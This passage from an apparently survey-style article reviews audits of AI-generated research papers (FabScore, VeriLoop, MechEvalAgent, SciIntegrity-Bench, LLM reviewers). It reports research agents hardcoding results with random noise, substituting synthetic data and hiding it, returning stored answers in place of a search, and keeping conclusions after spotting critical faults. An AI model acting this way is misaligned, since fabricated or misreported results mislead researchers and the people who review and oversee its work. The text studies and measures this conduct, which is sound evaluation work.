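In another run, ABE-Ralph could not download the pretrained weights for PEGASUS, a model that summarizes text, so it trained the model from scratch for three passes over 50,000 examples. PEGASUS then scored 32% below one rival and 55% below another. This is almost the same problem as the HTML page in the PSNR case, but here the system carried on and produced a result that seems to refute the original paper. The code ran and the scores were real, but they came from a model without the pretraining that PEGASUS was designed to test.

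These counts are less reliable than those from the AutoSOTA audit. ABE-Ralph's software assigns the failure types partly by searching for phrases such as "never started", and Yu and colleagues give no manual audit to compare them with. They also give two incompatible accounts of one failure. In one, the agent replaced a text generator with a string lookup, and in the other, the generator answered from memory after its search failed. Limited hardware probably explains many of the incomplete runs, since the only contract they print in full specifies a laptop graphics card with 8 GB of memory.

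### Why half the repositories could not be checked

AutoSOTA downloads datasets and base models before it starts work, so it presumably had most of the files that were missing from the 79 repositories. The research may have been sound, but outsiders can't repeat it with what is available now.

Releasing code is the most common form of openness among research agents, but it does little about this problem. In the survey by Ding and colleagues, 71% of systems release their prompts, but only 38% release random seeds or execution traces. Among the 19 systems that work on AI and machine learning, 42% do. One person assigned most of the survey's labels, though a second coder agreed with 90% of the labels for released files in a sample of ten systems. Ding and colleagues did not test whether the released repositories run, so an auditor may be able to use fewer of them than these figures suggest.

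A missing seed makes it hard to interpret a disagreement between a paper and a rerun. If the paper reports 87.3% and the rerun gives 86.1%, the difference could be chance or exaggeration, and running the original seed could help settle which. When a rerun is impossible, an auditor can use a trace to check that the original run logged 87.3% and which settings it used. This is weaker evidence than a rerun, since the log comes from the system under audit. Without the missing files or a trace, the auditor can only report the number as "unverifiable".

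Shen and colleagues found inconsistencies in 29% of the AutoSOTA repositories they could audit. Because they could not verify the other 92, the share among all 188 could be anywhere from 15%, if all 92 are sound, to 64%, if all 92 are inconsistent.

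## FabScore: 144 AI-generated papers audited claim by claim

In *FABSCORE* (2026), Chen, Zhao and colleagues used their tool, FabScore, to examine 6,978 claims in 144 papers, all of which came with code. They counted individual numbers, whereas Shen and colleagues reported ReAgent's results by repository, which counted a project with one faulty number the same as a project with fifty.

Ninety of the papers came from three research agents, 30 from each: the first AI Scientist, FARS, and MLR-Agent, which some of the same researchers had built for *MLR-Bench*. The other 54 were submissions to Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025 that required an AI system as the main author. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, by the organisers (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025), reports 253 complete submissions and 48 acceptances. People could be co-authors,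 and only about one in six accepted papers used a specialised research agent, so these 54 papers reflect what people and general-purpose models produce together.

### From a number to a verdict

A coding agent, a language model that can read files and run commands, carries out all four of FabScore's stages. The main audit used Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

In the first stage, the agent lists the claims to check, which are every number in the results tables, the label of every figure, and any numbers in the text of the results section that aren't in the tables. It skips captions, settings such as the batch size, and statements without a measured value, including conclusions stated only in words. The prompt's examples of sentences to skip include "Trust calibration error became negligible by epoch 5", where the only number is a point in the training schedule. FabScore also doesn't check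 whether cited papers exist.

In the second stage, static analysis, the agent reads the paper and the repository and settles whatever it can without running anything. A missing file does not count as fabrication. To verify a figure, the agent has to find the data behind the plot and not just the image file, which might come from an earlier experiment.

Claims that remain open go to the third stage, where the agent runs code. It checks them one at a time, using the smallest command that could settle the claim, and it can reuse the output of earlier runs. If a results file is missing but a script could regenerate it, the agent has to try the script first. It must not edit the original code.

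In the last stage, each claim gets one of six verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---:|
| Verified | Code, saved outputs or a new run support the claim | 50.0% |
| No code files, or insufficient evidence | Two separate verdicts, which together make up the unverifiable claims | 28.8% |
| Data fabrication | The code uses different data from the paper | 1.4% |
| Experiment fabrication | The code follows a different procedure from the paper | 16.8% |
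| Result fabrication | Data and procedure match, but the number does not | 3.0% |

When a claim fails in several ways, FabScore labels only the earliest failure, in the order data, experiment, result. For example, Submission 307 to Agents4Science reported a 15–30% relative improvement in F1 score on real datasets. The repository contained no such comparison, only typed-in F1 scores and a comment about creating synthetic data "for demonstration". Typed-in scores normally count as experiment fabrication, but the data problem comes first, so FabScore labeled the claim data fabrication. The shares in the table therefore show where claims first went wrong, and they may understate how many reported numbers also conflict with the logs.

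The three fabrication verdicts include ordinary mistakes. For example, a badly implemented formula or a script that crashes because of a basic defect counts as experiment fabrication. The agent can also mark a claim "verified" based on saved outputs, without running the code again.

### A success rate without any episodes

Chen and colleagues describe one case in enough detail to trace it from the paper to the code. *Co-Alignment* (2025) proposes BiCA, a method for training an AI system and its human partner to adapt to each other. In the experiments, a second program stands in for the human, and the two programs have to navigate a simple grid world together. The abstract reports a success rate of 85.5% for BiCA and 70.3% for the baseline.

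The paper defines the success rate as the share of episodes (attempts at the task) in which the pair reaches the goal within the step limit:

success rate = episodes that reach the goal in time / all episodes.

To measure 85.5%, an evaluation script could run 200 episodes and count 171 successes. FabScore's first stage recorded the claim as "Table 2, Success Rate, BiCA: 85.5 ± 4.5%", and the agent then looked for the code that produced it. In outline, the evaluation script does this:

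```
base_success_rate = 0.85
success_rate = base_success_rate + np.random.normal(0, spread)
```

The second line adds random noise from a bell curve centred on zero. The result varies from run to run like a real measurement, but it doesn't depend on whether anyone reaches a goal. Since the script contradicts the definition in the paper, FabScore's verdict was experiment fabrication. Result fabrication would have been the wrong label because the reported number roughly matches the script's output.

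An execution check would pass this script, and a comparison with the logs probably would too.

A careful reader might have become suspicious even without the code. The paper reports results for 15 variants of BiCA with changed settings or components, reportedly tested in the same environment with the same step limit. The variants' success rates range from 3% to 16%. It would be strange if all these changes, including opposite changes to the same setting, reduced success that much in a method that otherwise succeeds 85% of the time. The 15 rates are all multiples of 1/32, which suggests 32 episodes per variant, although the paper describes 500.

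None of this shows that anyone meant to deceive. The authors say that models drafted the code and that human researchers reviewed, debugged and validated all of it. If so, human review did not prevent the problem.

### What the fabrications consist of

FabScore labelled 1,479 claims as fabricated, or 21.2%. Of these, 1,174 were experiment fabrications, 206 were result fabrications and 99 were data fabrications. Chen and colleagues had Claude sort them by cause:

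| Type | Most common causes | Share of the type |
|---|---|---:|
| Experiment | Simulated or hardcoded values replace part of the experiment | 44.6% |
| | A formula or metric gives wrong values | 24.0% |
| | Steps are missing, bypassed or in the wrong order | 18.8% |
| Data | Synthetic data replaces the real data in the paper | 64.6% |
| | The dataset name is wrong or does not exist | 21.2% |
| | Values in the paper conflict with the data files | 14.1% |
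| Result | The number conflicts with saved logs or files | 85.9% |
| | The number conflicts with a new run | 10.2% |
| | The number is mathematically impossible | 2.9% |

One FARS paper reported a difference of about 10 percentage points in a true positive rate, but its own results file recorded 2.2. No other file in the repository supported the larger figure.

Only about 21 of the 1,479 fabrications were numbers that conflicted with a new run of the code. Running the code may also have exposed some of the roughly 41 experiment fabrications that came from bugs, but an auditor could find most of the rest by reading. The execution stage may have confirmed many sound claims too, though the published results don't separate claims that FabScore verified by running code from those it verified by reading.

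Chen and colleagues suggest that agents take shortcuts when an idea is too complex for them to implement. This is plausible and fits the invented data in *MLR-Bench*, but the audit did not measure how complex the ideas were. Also, a model inferred the causes from FabScore's own explanations. These can show that a script simulates its results, but they are weak evidence of why the agent wrote it that way.

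### Rates by source

The overall figure of 21.2% combines very different groups of papers:

| Source | Papers | Claims | Verified | Unverifiable | Fabricated | Papers with a fabrication |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AI Scientist | 30 | 1,271 | 82.5% | 3.6% | 13.9% | 43.3% |
| MLR-Agent | 30 | 530 | 41.7% | 7.4% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 27 | 2,438 | 19.8% | 68.5% | 11.7% | 59.3% |
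| Agents4Science, rejected | 27 | 1,387 | 30.0% | 16.5% | 53.6% | 81.5% |
| FARS | 30 | 1,352 | 97.9% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 10.0% |

About half of the fabricated claims come from 22 rejected conference papers. One hardcoded script can invalidate a whole table, so claims within a paper tend to fail together. The accepted conference papers contain more than 80% of the unverifiable claims. Adding more papers from one source could change the overall rates considerably, so the rates are weak evidence about AI-generated research in general.

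FabScore classified 11.7% of the claims in accepted papers as fabricated, compared with 53.6% in rejected papers. Much of this gap comes from missing evidence, because FabScore could reach a definite verdict on less than a third of the accepted papers' claims. Among claims with a definite verdict, 37% were fabricated in the accepted papers and 64% in the rejected ones.

Of the 27 accepted submissions, 16 contained at least one fabrication, compared with 22 of the 27 rejected ones. If acceptance had nothing to do with fabrication, a gap at least this large would still occur about one time in seven. This is weak evidence that the conference's selection favoured sounder papers, and the selection clearly did not keep fabrications out.

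FabScore audited all 27 accepted papers that had available code and could not audit the other 21. Chen and colleagues also report that 70.4% of the 54 submissions contained a fabrication. Accepted papers make up half of that sample, but the conference accepted only 19% of complete submissions. Weighted by the actual acceptance rate, the figure would be about 77%, if the papers without code resembled those with it.

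The differences between the research agents' results are hard to explain because the agents themselves differ in so many ways. The AI Scientist papers had no data fabrications, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the agent's fixed datasets and code templates. AutoSOTA, which also starts from working code, had no invented datasets either. MLR-Agent had no template, and 13.6% of its claims were data fabrications.

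Chen and colleagues suggest that FARS did well because it has more advanced models and a more sophisticated design with several agents, though their own comparison lists its models as unknown. Another possible reason, described in *FARS*, is that the system saves its results in a fixed place for the writing stage, which then checks the numbers in the draft against the source files. FabScore tests almost the same thing, so FARS should do well on it. A good score doesn't make the papers good research. Human reviewers gave them an average of 3.2 out of 10, mostly criticising the experiments as too narrow.

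### Few false flags, but many misses

To test FabScore, Chen and colleagues recruited six people with experience in AI research, who checked its flags in 30 randomly selected papers. Two of them judged each flag separately and then agreed on a verdict. The researchers tried FabScore with Claude Code and with Codex, which ran on GPT-5.4:

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flagged as fabricated | 144 | 337 |
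| Confirmed by the experts | 142 | 270 |
| Precision | 98.6% | 80.1% |
| Confirmed, with the right type of fabrication | 119 | 249 |

The main audit used Claude Code because of its precision. The 98.6% figure may be slightly too high, since the experts could see FabScore's verdict and explanation while they judged each flag. The flags also come from only 30 papers and often share a cause, so they provide less evidence than 144 independent cases would. Even so, a flag from Claude Code was very likely to be right.

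Codex's lower precision came mostly from calling claims fabricated without enough evidence. Of its 67 unconfirmed flags, the experts labelled 58 "insufficient evidence" and only nine "verified". This is a serious fault if people use Codex to accuse others of fabrication, but a smaller one if human auditors use it to decide which claims to check.

The experts checked only flagged claims, because finding every fabrication by hand would have taken too long. Chen and colleagues therefore could not measure recall, and they list this as a limitation. However, we can estimate an upper limit on Claude Code's recall if both agents divided the papers into claims in the same way. The 30 papers contained at least the 270 fabrications that Codex found and the experts confirmed. Claude Code found 142, so its recall was at most 142/270, or about 53%, and lower if it found any that Codex missed.

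That condition may not hold, because in the released code, *FabScore*, the user's choice of agent also applies to the extraction stage, so Codex may have worked from a longer list of claims. If so, part of the gap between 142 and 270 could come from counting the same faults as more claims. It could also come from a handful of papers with large hardcoded tables, in which case Claude Code might miss many claims but few faulty papers.

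If the condition holds, and the ratio is similar in the other 114 papers, at least about 40% of all the claims were fabricated, not 21.2%. This is a rough extrapolation from a small sample, but it suggests that 21.2% is more likely to be too low than too high, since nearly all of Claude Code's flags were correct and it probably missed many fabrications.

Claude Code disagreed with the experts about the type of fabrication in 25 cases, and in 18 of them it reported a result fabrication where they saw an experiment fabrication. Chen and colleagues conclude that it tends to rely on surface evidence, such as a conflict between the paper and the logs, without analysing the code more deeply. An agent with this habit would probably pass a claim when the logs agree with the paper but the code behind them is wrong.

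Human volunteers who reviewed FARS papers with access to the code, logs and raw outputs reported integrity violations in 39 of 140 papers (28%), compared with FabScore's 10%. The two rates aren't directly comparable because the volunteers also looked for problems outside FabScore's scope, such as invented references and flawed experimental designs. But 20 of their reviews described invented methods or baselines, which FabScore should classify as experiment fabrication. Each paper had at most three reviews, so these 20 cover at least seven papers. FabScore found no experiment fabrication in its 30 FARS papers, which could be chance or could mean it missed some.

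### Comparison with the conference's AI reviewers

Three language models had already reviewed every complete submission to Agents4Science: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Chen and colleagues took the 1,027 fabrications that FabScore had found in 38 of the submissions and checked how many the reviewers had also criticised. The answer was 142, or 13.8%. (It is a coincidence that the experts also confirmed 142 of Claude Code's flags.)

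| Type of fabrication | Found by FabScore | Also criticised by an AI reviewer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Data | 27 | 51.9% |
| Experiment | 883 | 10.2% |
| Result | 117 | 32.5% |
| All | 1,027 | 13.8% |

Reviewers caught experiment fabrications least often, probably because a hardcoded success rate looks the same as a measured one in a results table. Forty-nine reviews criticised at least one of the fabricated claims. In 31 of them, the main issue was a contradiction within the paper, such as one between the abstract and a table. Only two pointed out a mismatch between the paper and its code.

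The low overall figure is partly due to the reviewers' task. Bianchi and colleagues asked them to score each paper from 1 to 6 using the reviewing guidelines of NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference. A reviewer can do that well without listing every unsupported number. Agents4Science handled code separately, and its *Paper Submissions* page lists the result of an automated codebase audit alongside the review scores. Chen and colleagues compared FabScore with the reviews rather than with that audit, which would have been a closer match.

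The 13.8% figure also depends on the counting method. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had also produced FabScore's flags, classified each claim as covered or not covered by a review. Its instructions required the review to mention the specific claim and criticise it. If a paper has a table of 40 simulated numbers and a reviewer objects to two of them, the reviewer gets credit for two fabrications out of 40, even though an editor would have enough reason to investigate the whole table. The share of faulty papers in which a reviewer noticed something wrong would be more useful here, and it is probably much higher than 13.8%.

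The comparison also includes only faults that FabScore flagged, so FabScore finds 100% of them by definition, and a fault that only a reviewer noticed doesn't appear. Bianchi and colleagues give some examples of what the reviewers caught. One submission reported an R² of 0.0148 in the text and 0.005 in a table. Another named two different genes as the best predictor of patients' outcomes. FabScore might have caught the first fault, but it could easily have missed the second because its extraction stage looks for numbers rather than names.

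## What language-model reviewers find without running code

The AI reviewers at Agents4Science criticised only 13.8% of the fabrications that FabScore flagged, but most of those faults were in the code. Many other errors are in the paper itself. A reader needs no repository to find a false proof or a total that doesn't match its table, and can look for them even when the authors released nothing. Reading is also cheap. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, checked 2,500 published machine-learning papers with a language model and put the cost at less than $0.50 a paper. (Bianchi also helped to organise Agents4Science.)

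### 263 real mistakes out of 316

The checker uses two instances of GPT-5. The first reads the paper and lists objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and contradictions between text and tables. The second rechecks each item, removes those it classifies as false alarms, and labels a mistake "potentially substantive" if it could change a result or mislead a typical reader. Both ignore novelty, writing quality and experimental design.

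Some of the mistakes are trivial, such as giving 500 optimization steps in the text and 1,000 in a table. Others are serious, such as an error in an ICLR 2021 paper's proof of a theorem about networks that turn a graph into a numerical representation. According to the theorem, different graphs always get different representations if the network's component functions are injective, meaning they never give the same output for two different inputs. The proof assumed that two graphs with the same representation must also match node by node. The checker flagged this assumption on the grounds that the network's last step pools the values from all nodes into one unordered collection, so two graphs can have the same collection without matching node by node.

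A human reviewer then showed that the theorem itself was false. Take two graphs, each with two unconnected nodes, and a network with a single layer that swaps 0 with 1 and 2 with 3:

| | Starting values | After the layer | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| First graph | 0, 2 | 1, 3 | {0, 1, 2, 3} |
| Second graph | 1, 3 | 0, 2 | {0, 1, 2, 3} |

The swap is injective and the graphs are different, but they get the same representation. Running the paper's experiments would not have tested this.

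The checker flagged something in 99.2% of the 2,500 papers and averaged 4.7 flags per paper. To estimate its precision, Bianchi and colleagues drew 60 papers at random from those with at least one potentially substantive flag. These papers had 316 flags of all kinds. The researchers divided the papers among themselves, judged every flag and confirmed 263, or 83.2%. Many of the false alarms came from the software that converted PDFs to text. In one case, it dropped a square root, and the checker reported the resulting formula as wrong.

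The judges had built the checker themselves, so the precision figure may be slightly too high. It also covers only papers with a potentially substantive flag, which make up 24% to 36% of the total, depending on where the papers appeared. Precision in the other papers could be higher or lower.

A bigger problem is that the 83.2% figure gives a wrong cross-reference the same weight as a broken proof. The checker had labelled 76 of the 263 confirmed mistakes as substantive, and the researchers agreed with that label for 62 of them. Their breakdown leaves out the 53 false alarms, some of which may also have been labelled substantive. A "substantive" flag was therefore fully correct between 48% of the time (62 of 129, if all the false alarms had that label) and 82% (62 of 76, if none did).

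Precision also doesn't measure how many mistakes the checker missed. Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them. If it found natural mistakes at the same rate, and precision were the same across all papers, the average paper would contain about 6.5 mistakes (4.7 × 0.832 / 0.60). This estimate is very rough because nobody knows whether planted mistakes are as hard to find as natural ones. The number of flags per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025, but we can't tell whether false alarms rose too from a single precision figure for all years.

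Recall varies a lot between systems. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30, while all the systems together caught 93. For each of the seven errors that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. He did not measure false positives, so the systems' combined findings may also include many false alarms.

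The 60% for GPT-5 is probably out of date, because newer models do better. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) measured recall on single errors planted in papers that evaluate public policies. Recall rose from around 30% with the first reasoning models to 99% with Codex 5.6 Sol in July 2026. Codex can also run code, so the 99% may not reflect reading alone.

### Flags that experts have checked, and flags that they haven't

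Some researchers now use language models to look for errors in older work in their own fields. *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) describes how one mathematician checked a few dozen published papers this way. The AI flagged mistakes in five of them, including a proof in a 2023 paper he co-wrote, and all five were real. A checker with 80% precision would be right five times out of five about a third of the time, so this is weak evidence of near-perfect precision. But his approach is a good example of how to use such a checker, because he understood the mathematics and verified every flag before reporting it.

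A widely shared post in November 2026, which reported 872 "major errors" that Claude Opus 5.5 had found in astrophysics papers, shows what can happen without that step. *In defense of astrophysics*, by the computer scientist Durrett (2026), gives the verdicts of Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist who looked at a few of the claims about papers he knew. The first item on the list disputed a paper's statement that its simulations agreed with observations. Torrey thought that the wording was perhaps generous but that the evidence supported it, and that the model's correction relied too much on a calibration that the field generally avoids. Because he chose papers he knew, his verdicts can't tell us what share of the 872 claims are correct, but they do show that a questionable claim can look convincing to anyone outside the field.

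In the talk *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI*, Udell (2026) presented 1,105 candidate findings from a Stanford audit of 50 optimization papers, half from each of two journals. The findings have not yet been confirmed or rejected, so their precision is unknown. The talk also cites the 263 confirmed mistakes out of 316, but that result belongs to Bianchi and colleagues and doesn't apply to the 1,105 findings.

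Udell's agents do more than read. They start with a paper's main claims, rebuild the experiments from its description, run the authors' code and compare the results. The examples in the talk suggest how much of this a given error requires:

| Candidate finding | Evidence that could expose it |
|---|---|
| A theorem's conclusion becomes 0 ≥ 2 in a small example | The paper |
| A method "consistently outperforms" others, but the paper's tables show losses | The paper |
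| A method described as the first of its kind has a published predecessor | The paper and earlier literature |
| The proof uses Euclidean distance, but the code adds up absolute values | The paper and the code |
| The paper claims a 2.5× speedup, but the released timings show 1.32× | The paper and the data |
| An "exact" minimization routine returns 3 when the minimum is 2 | A run of the code |

### Scores depend on the wording

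An editor can check a specific objection, such as a contradiction between two tables, much more easily than a score of 6 out of 10. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, had language models rewrite 60 ICLR submissions without new experiments. AI reviewers scored the rewritten versions an average of 0.45 points higher than the originals on a ten-point scale, across 24 combinations of instructions, rewriting models and reviewing models.

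The score rose even though the research had not improved. Clearer writing might deserve a slightly higher score, but most of the changes were stylistic, with more hedging and more emphatic words. Some edits also added interpretations that the experiments didn't support, so the increase may not come from wording alone.

The AI scores correlated only weakly with human scores for the same papers (*r* = 0.15), but more strongly with each other (*r* = 0.49). This is a good reason not to treat agreement between several AI reviewers as independent confirmation. Their individual objections may still be right, and Baumann and colleagues accept that AI may be suitable for tasks where people can quickly verify the output.

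Reviewers who read only the text can also object to an honest paper almost as often as to a misleading one. Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, summarizes an experiment by Ahmad and colleagues in which research agents reviewed each other's work. Text-only referees found the problem in 11 of 16 flawed drafts. The 16 corrected versions openly disclosed the limitation, but the referees repeated the objection to 10 of them, treating the disclosure as the original fault.

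Many of the referees' criticisms still mattered. An agent acting as guest editor turned 276 of them into scripts and ran the scripts on the authors' data. The headline conclusion failed in 77 of the 156 tests based on major criticisms and in 24 of the 120 based on minor ones. A text-only referee may therefore be useful for suggesting tests, even if its verdict on a paper is unreliable.

### Running interpretability research

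Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, built MechEvalAgent, an evaluator that reads a paper, then inspects and runs its code. They tested it on 30 projects in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the internal parts of a neural network produce its behaviour. Ten were replications by a research agent, ten were the agent's attempts at open-ended questions, and ten were repositories written by people. MechEvalAgent answered pass-or-fail questions about whether the evidence supported the claims, whether the results were reproducible, and whether the findings held for new models or data.

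Three of the researchers answered the same questions by hand, one person per project, and spent an average of 2.2 hours on each project. MechEvalAgent's answers matched theirs more than 80% of the time. It caught 67 of the 87 failures they found and reported another 51.

Not all of these 51 are confirmed errors. MechEvalAgent judged each project three times and failed an item if any run failed it, which increases the number of flags. Some disagreements were about definitions. For example, MechEvalAgent often marked repeated blocks of code as redundant, while the human judges did not. Still, the judges rated its explanations above 4.7 out of 5 on average, so they evidently found most of them reasonable.

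A rerun exposed one of the additional failures. A research agent had reported a correlation of 0.66 for its account of how a model predicts acronyms. MechEvalAgent's rerun gave 0.72, because the research agent had used only the first 20 examples without saying so. The human judge found no problem. The limit of 20 is visible in the code, but a reader would have had little reason to look for it before seeing the two results differ.

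Running the code can also clear a project of suspicion. Human judges criticised an agent for switching to another model without justification, but the code made the switch only if the first model failed to load.

Other failures could be found without running code. One report said that the evidence "strongly supports" its hypothesis even though the key measure of performance was −4.2%, so a careful reader could have objected. Two experiments in a human-written paper had no code, which anyone looking through the repository would see. The human judges also caught 20 failures that MechEvalAgent missed. In one, the report presented a neuron's value of +0.13 as an average over all tasks, although it came from a single translation task.

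### The same reviewer with and without the files

Bai and colleagues also tested two restricted versions of MechEvalAgent. One read only the report, and the other could read the whole repository but not run anything. Agreement with the human judges fell to about 45% on average.

That is slightly worse than a coin toss, which would agree about half the time on pass-or-fail questions. Both versions marked too many items as failed, perhaps because they failed items they couldn't verify, especially since some questions were about whether the code ran. The drop therefore shows that a reviewer that doesn't run the code can't complete a checklist designed for one that does, but it probably exaggerates how much worse such a reviewer is at finding errors.

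The experiment by Luo and colleagues, in which access to logs and code raised a model's accuracy from 51% to 74%, is a cleaner test because the task stayed the same. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, never ran the code. The gain varied by type of flaw:

| Flaw | Paper alone | With logs and code | Gain (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 34.5 |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% | 24.5 |
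| Selecting results by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% | 16.5 |
| Inappropriate choice of benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% | 15.0 |

The two largest gains are for the flaws that Luo and colleagues planted. For data leakage, they describe changing the code and logs but not the paper, so a model that read only the paper could hardly have done better than chance. The other two flaws apparently occurred naturally, so their gains of around 15 points are probably a better guide to how much access helps. Those gains come from an older model, and a stronger one might gain more or less.

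A model that reads the code without the paper can miss mismatches between them, such as a script that trains on half the data when the paper says it used all of it. *ReproRepo* (2026) compared how well GPT-5.5 predicted reproducibility problems from the code alone and from the code and paper together. Adding the paper improved every measure, and the share of papers for which one of ten guesses exactly matched a known problem rose by nine percentage points.

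### Agents that review their own reports

Research agents often review their own drafts, with access to all the files. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, using AutoResearchEval, a set of 100 tasks based on published papers in seven scientific fields. Eight combinations of a model and an agent program attempted each task, for a total of 800 runs. Each run was supposed to end with the agent checking its own report.

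In 660 of the 800 runs (82.5%), the agent identified a critical problem and then reported its conclusion unchanged. One agent forecasting the energy load of heating and cooling systems noticed that its baseline was broken. The fix needed one line of code, but the agent did not make it and opened its abstract with the resulting false claim.

So the agents often find serious faults in their own work. The 82.5% counts runs with at least one ignored problem, but it does not measure recall, because Fei and colleagues had no complete list of faults to compare the self-reviews with. The count relies on another AI agent, which judged the runs by reading the reports, code and logs. On 50 runs that experts had labelled, this judge had a precision of 85% and a recall of 81% across all types of failure. Fei and colleagues are less confident in its labels for self-review, where even experts find it harder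 to agree.

They suggest that a system could refuse to release a report until the agent changes either the result or the claim. That would help with problems the agent admits to in its review, but agents sometimes write the admission elsewhere. In one run, the task was to search for the best configuration of a quantum error-correcting code. The submitted program returned a stored answer and ran the search only if someone changed a setting that the evaluation never touched. A comment in the program explained this, so anyone who read it would have known that no search had taken place. Running the program would only have produced the stored answer.

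## VeriLoop: fixed rules compared with a model that reads the files

Fei and colleagues suggest that a system refuse to release a faulty report, which requires a way to detect the fault. Yang and colleagues built VeriLoop to do this with two checks. Fixed rules check the agent's files, then a language model reads the same files, and the report is released only if it passes both checks. The team also ran the rules and several models separately on the same projects, so the results can be compared directly.

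*Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (2025) describes an earlier system whose gates test whether the promised files exist. A script with a wrong formula passes these gates as long as it writes its output. VeriLoop's rules also check what the files contain.

### What the rules look for

One set of rules traces numbers, treating 0.65 and 65% as the same value. Besides longer decimals that match nothing in the logs, it flags a number in the report if:

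- the log has the same digits with the opposite sign
- the number is on a row that names a log file but isn't in that file
- it belongs to a pair, such as a mean and its ± spread, that never appears together on one line of a log

The rule for unmatched decimals checks only numbers with at least three decimal places, presumably because shorter numbers match something by chance too often. It would therefore ignore the 87.3% in the example paper but check the same result written as 0.873.

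Another set of rules examines the Python scripts without running them. Python's parser turns each script into a tree of statements, and the rules search the tree for six patterns. These include results typed into a print statement, lists of constants assigned to a metric, random data generated after an error, and code that keeps whichever version has the best test accuracy. The rule about random data would catch the script that replaced a failed download with invented product reviews. BiCA's evaluation script would probably pass these checks, because it hard-codes a single success rate of 0.85 and adds noise to it outside any error handler.

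VeriLoop also keeps a ledger of claims. A claim starts as "proposed" and becomes "supported" only when it passes seven checks. Some of these inspect the evidence. For example, the log must match a stored hash (a fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file), and the agent can't reword a claim after the latest evidence has come in. Other checks rely on what the agent declares about its own work. An agent that picked its best result by test score could falsely enter "validation" as the basis for its choice, and the ledger would accept it.

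### A reversed sign and a wrong denominator

If a change in accuracy is −0.034 in a log but appears in the report as an improvement of 0.034, a search for the digits finds a match. VeriLoop's sign rule flags the number. The rules caught an error of this kind in one of the team's test projects.

They missed the script that divided the errors of separate segments by the size of the whole dataset. In that project, an agent had to model how the speed of a flame depends on pressure. For a segment *k* with *n*ₖ measurements and a sum of squared errors SSₖ, the root-mean-square error is

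RMSEₖ = √(SSₖ / *n*ₖ).

The script used the full sample size *n* instead of *n*ₖ, the number of measurements in the segment, so each reported error was √(*n*ₖ/*n*) times the correct value. If a segment had 25 of 100 measurements, its reported error would be half the correct one. The mistake also distorted the AIC, a score for choosing between models. With the usual formula, it would make splitting the data look better than it was.

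The values in the report matched the logged ones, so the number tracer passed them. The code rules flagged nothing because dividing by a sample size is normal.

### The scenarios behind the test

The flame-speed task comes from *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026), a set of 33 scenarios designed to tempt agents into misconduct, with three for each of 11 kinds of trap. In one, the data file contains column names but no data. In another, the agent has to use a particular online model but has no key for it. The flame-speed data contain a sudden jump that contradicts the expected physics. The model Kimi 2.5 Pro detected the jump and presented it as evidence of two combustion regimes, without considering a measurement error.

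Seven models attempted every scenario, for a total of 231 runs. Yang, Liu and Xu found explicit misconduct in 36 of them (15.6%). Their headline figure of 34.2% also includes runs they considered methodologically flawed but not dishonest, and these make up more than half of it.

The original prompt forbade agents to stop or report failure, so the researchers repeated the missing-data scenarios without that instruction. Agents completed the task with synthetic data in 36 of 63 runs with the instruction and 35 of 63 without it. But the number of runs in which they hid the substitution fell from 13 to 2. The pressure mainly affected whether agents admitted to inventing data. (The paper also states that every model invented data in all three missing-data scenarios, which these counts contradict.)

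The rates for individual traps are very uncertain because each trap has only three scenarios. The researchers also assigned the labels themselves and did not measure how well they agreed.

### Sixteen frozen projects

The main test of VeriLoop used the 16 projects from the earlier example of precision and recall. Yang and colleagues froze the files so that every checker saw the same ones. Claude Haiku and Codex had each produced eight of the projects, mostly from SciIntegrity-Bench scenarios. Seven projects were faulty. Two of these contained natural errors, and the other five were copies of clean projects with a planted fault. Each model judged each project three times, and the table gives its majority verdict.

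| Fault | Origin | Fixed rules | Claude Sonnet | Claude Haiku | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong denominator | Natural | Missed | Missed | Found | Found |
| Wrong total in a table | Natural | Blocked incidentally | Found | Found | Found |
| Reversed sign | Planted | Found | Found | Found | Found |
| Mock data | Planted | Found | Found | Found | Found |
| Tuning on test data | Planted | Found | Found | Found | Found |
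| Hardcoded result | Planted | Found | Found | Found | Found |
| Conclusion beyond the evidence | Planted | Missed | Found | Found | Found |
| Clean projects wrongly blocked | | 2 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

In the "incidental" block, the report gave total sales as 720.591 instead of 720.587. When the team corrected the total, the rules still blocked the project because they could not match 28 other figures that the report had converted to millions of dollars. Without the wrong total, this would have been a third false alarm. So every fault that the rules caught for the right reason was a planted one.

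Both false alarms came from the number tracer. One report described a result as "1.4598 percentage points below" another, while the log had −1.4598. The word "below" expressed the minus sign, but the rule flagged the number because the sign itself was missing. The other report gave a 95% confidence interval of 0.9965 to 0.9985 for an accuracy of 0.9975, based on 25 errors in 10,000 cases. The interval is correct, and the report explained how the agent had calculated it, but no log contained it.

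Codex found all seven faults without a false alarm, so adding the rules as a second hard block caught no more faults and stopped two clean reports. In this test, the rules' advantages are that they take milliseconds, need no paid model and always give the same answer. The last advantage matters less against Codex, which gave the same verdict all three times on every project. Claude Haiku was less consistent and wrongly blocked two clean projects once each.

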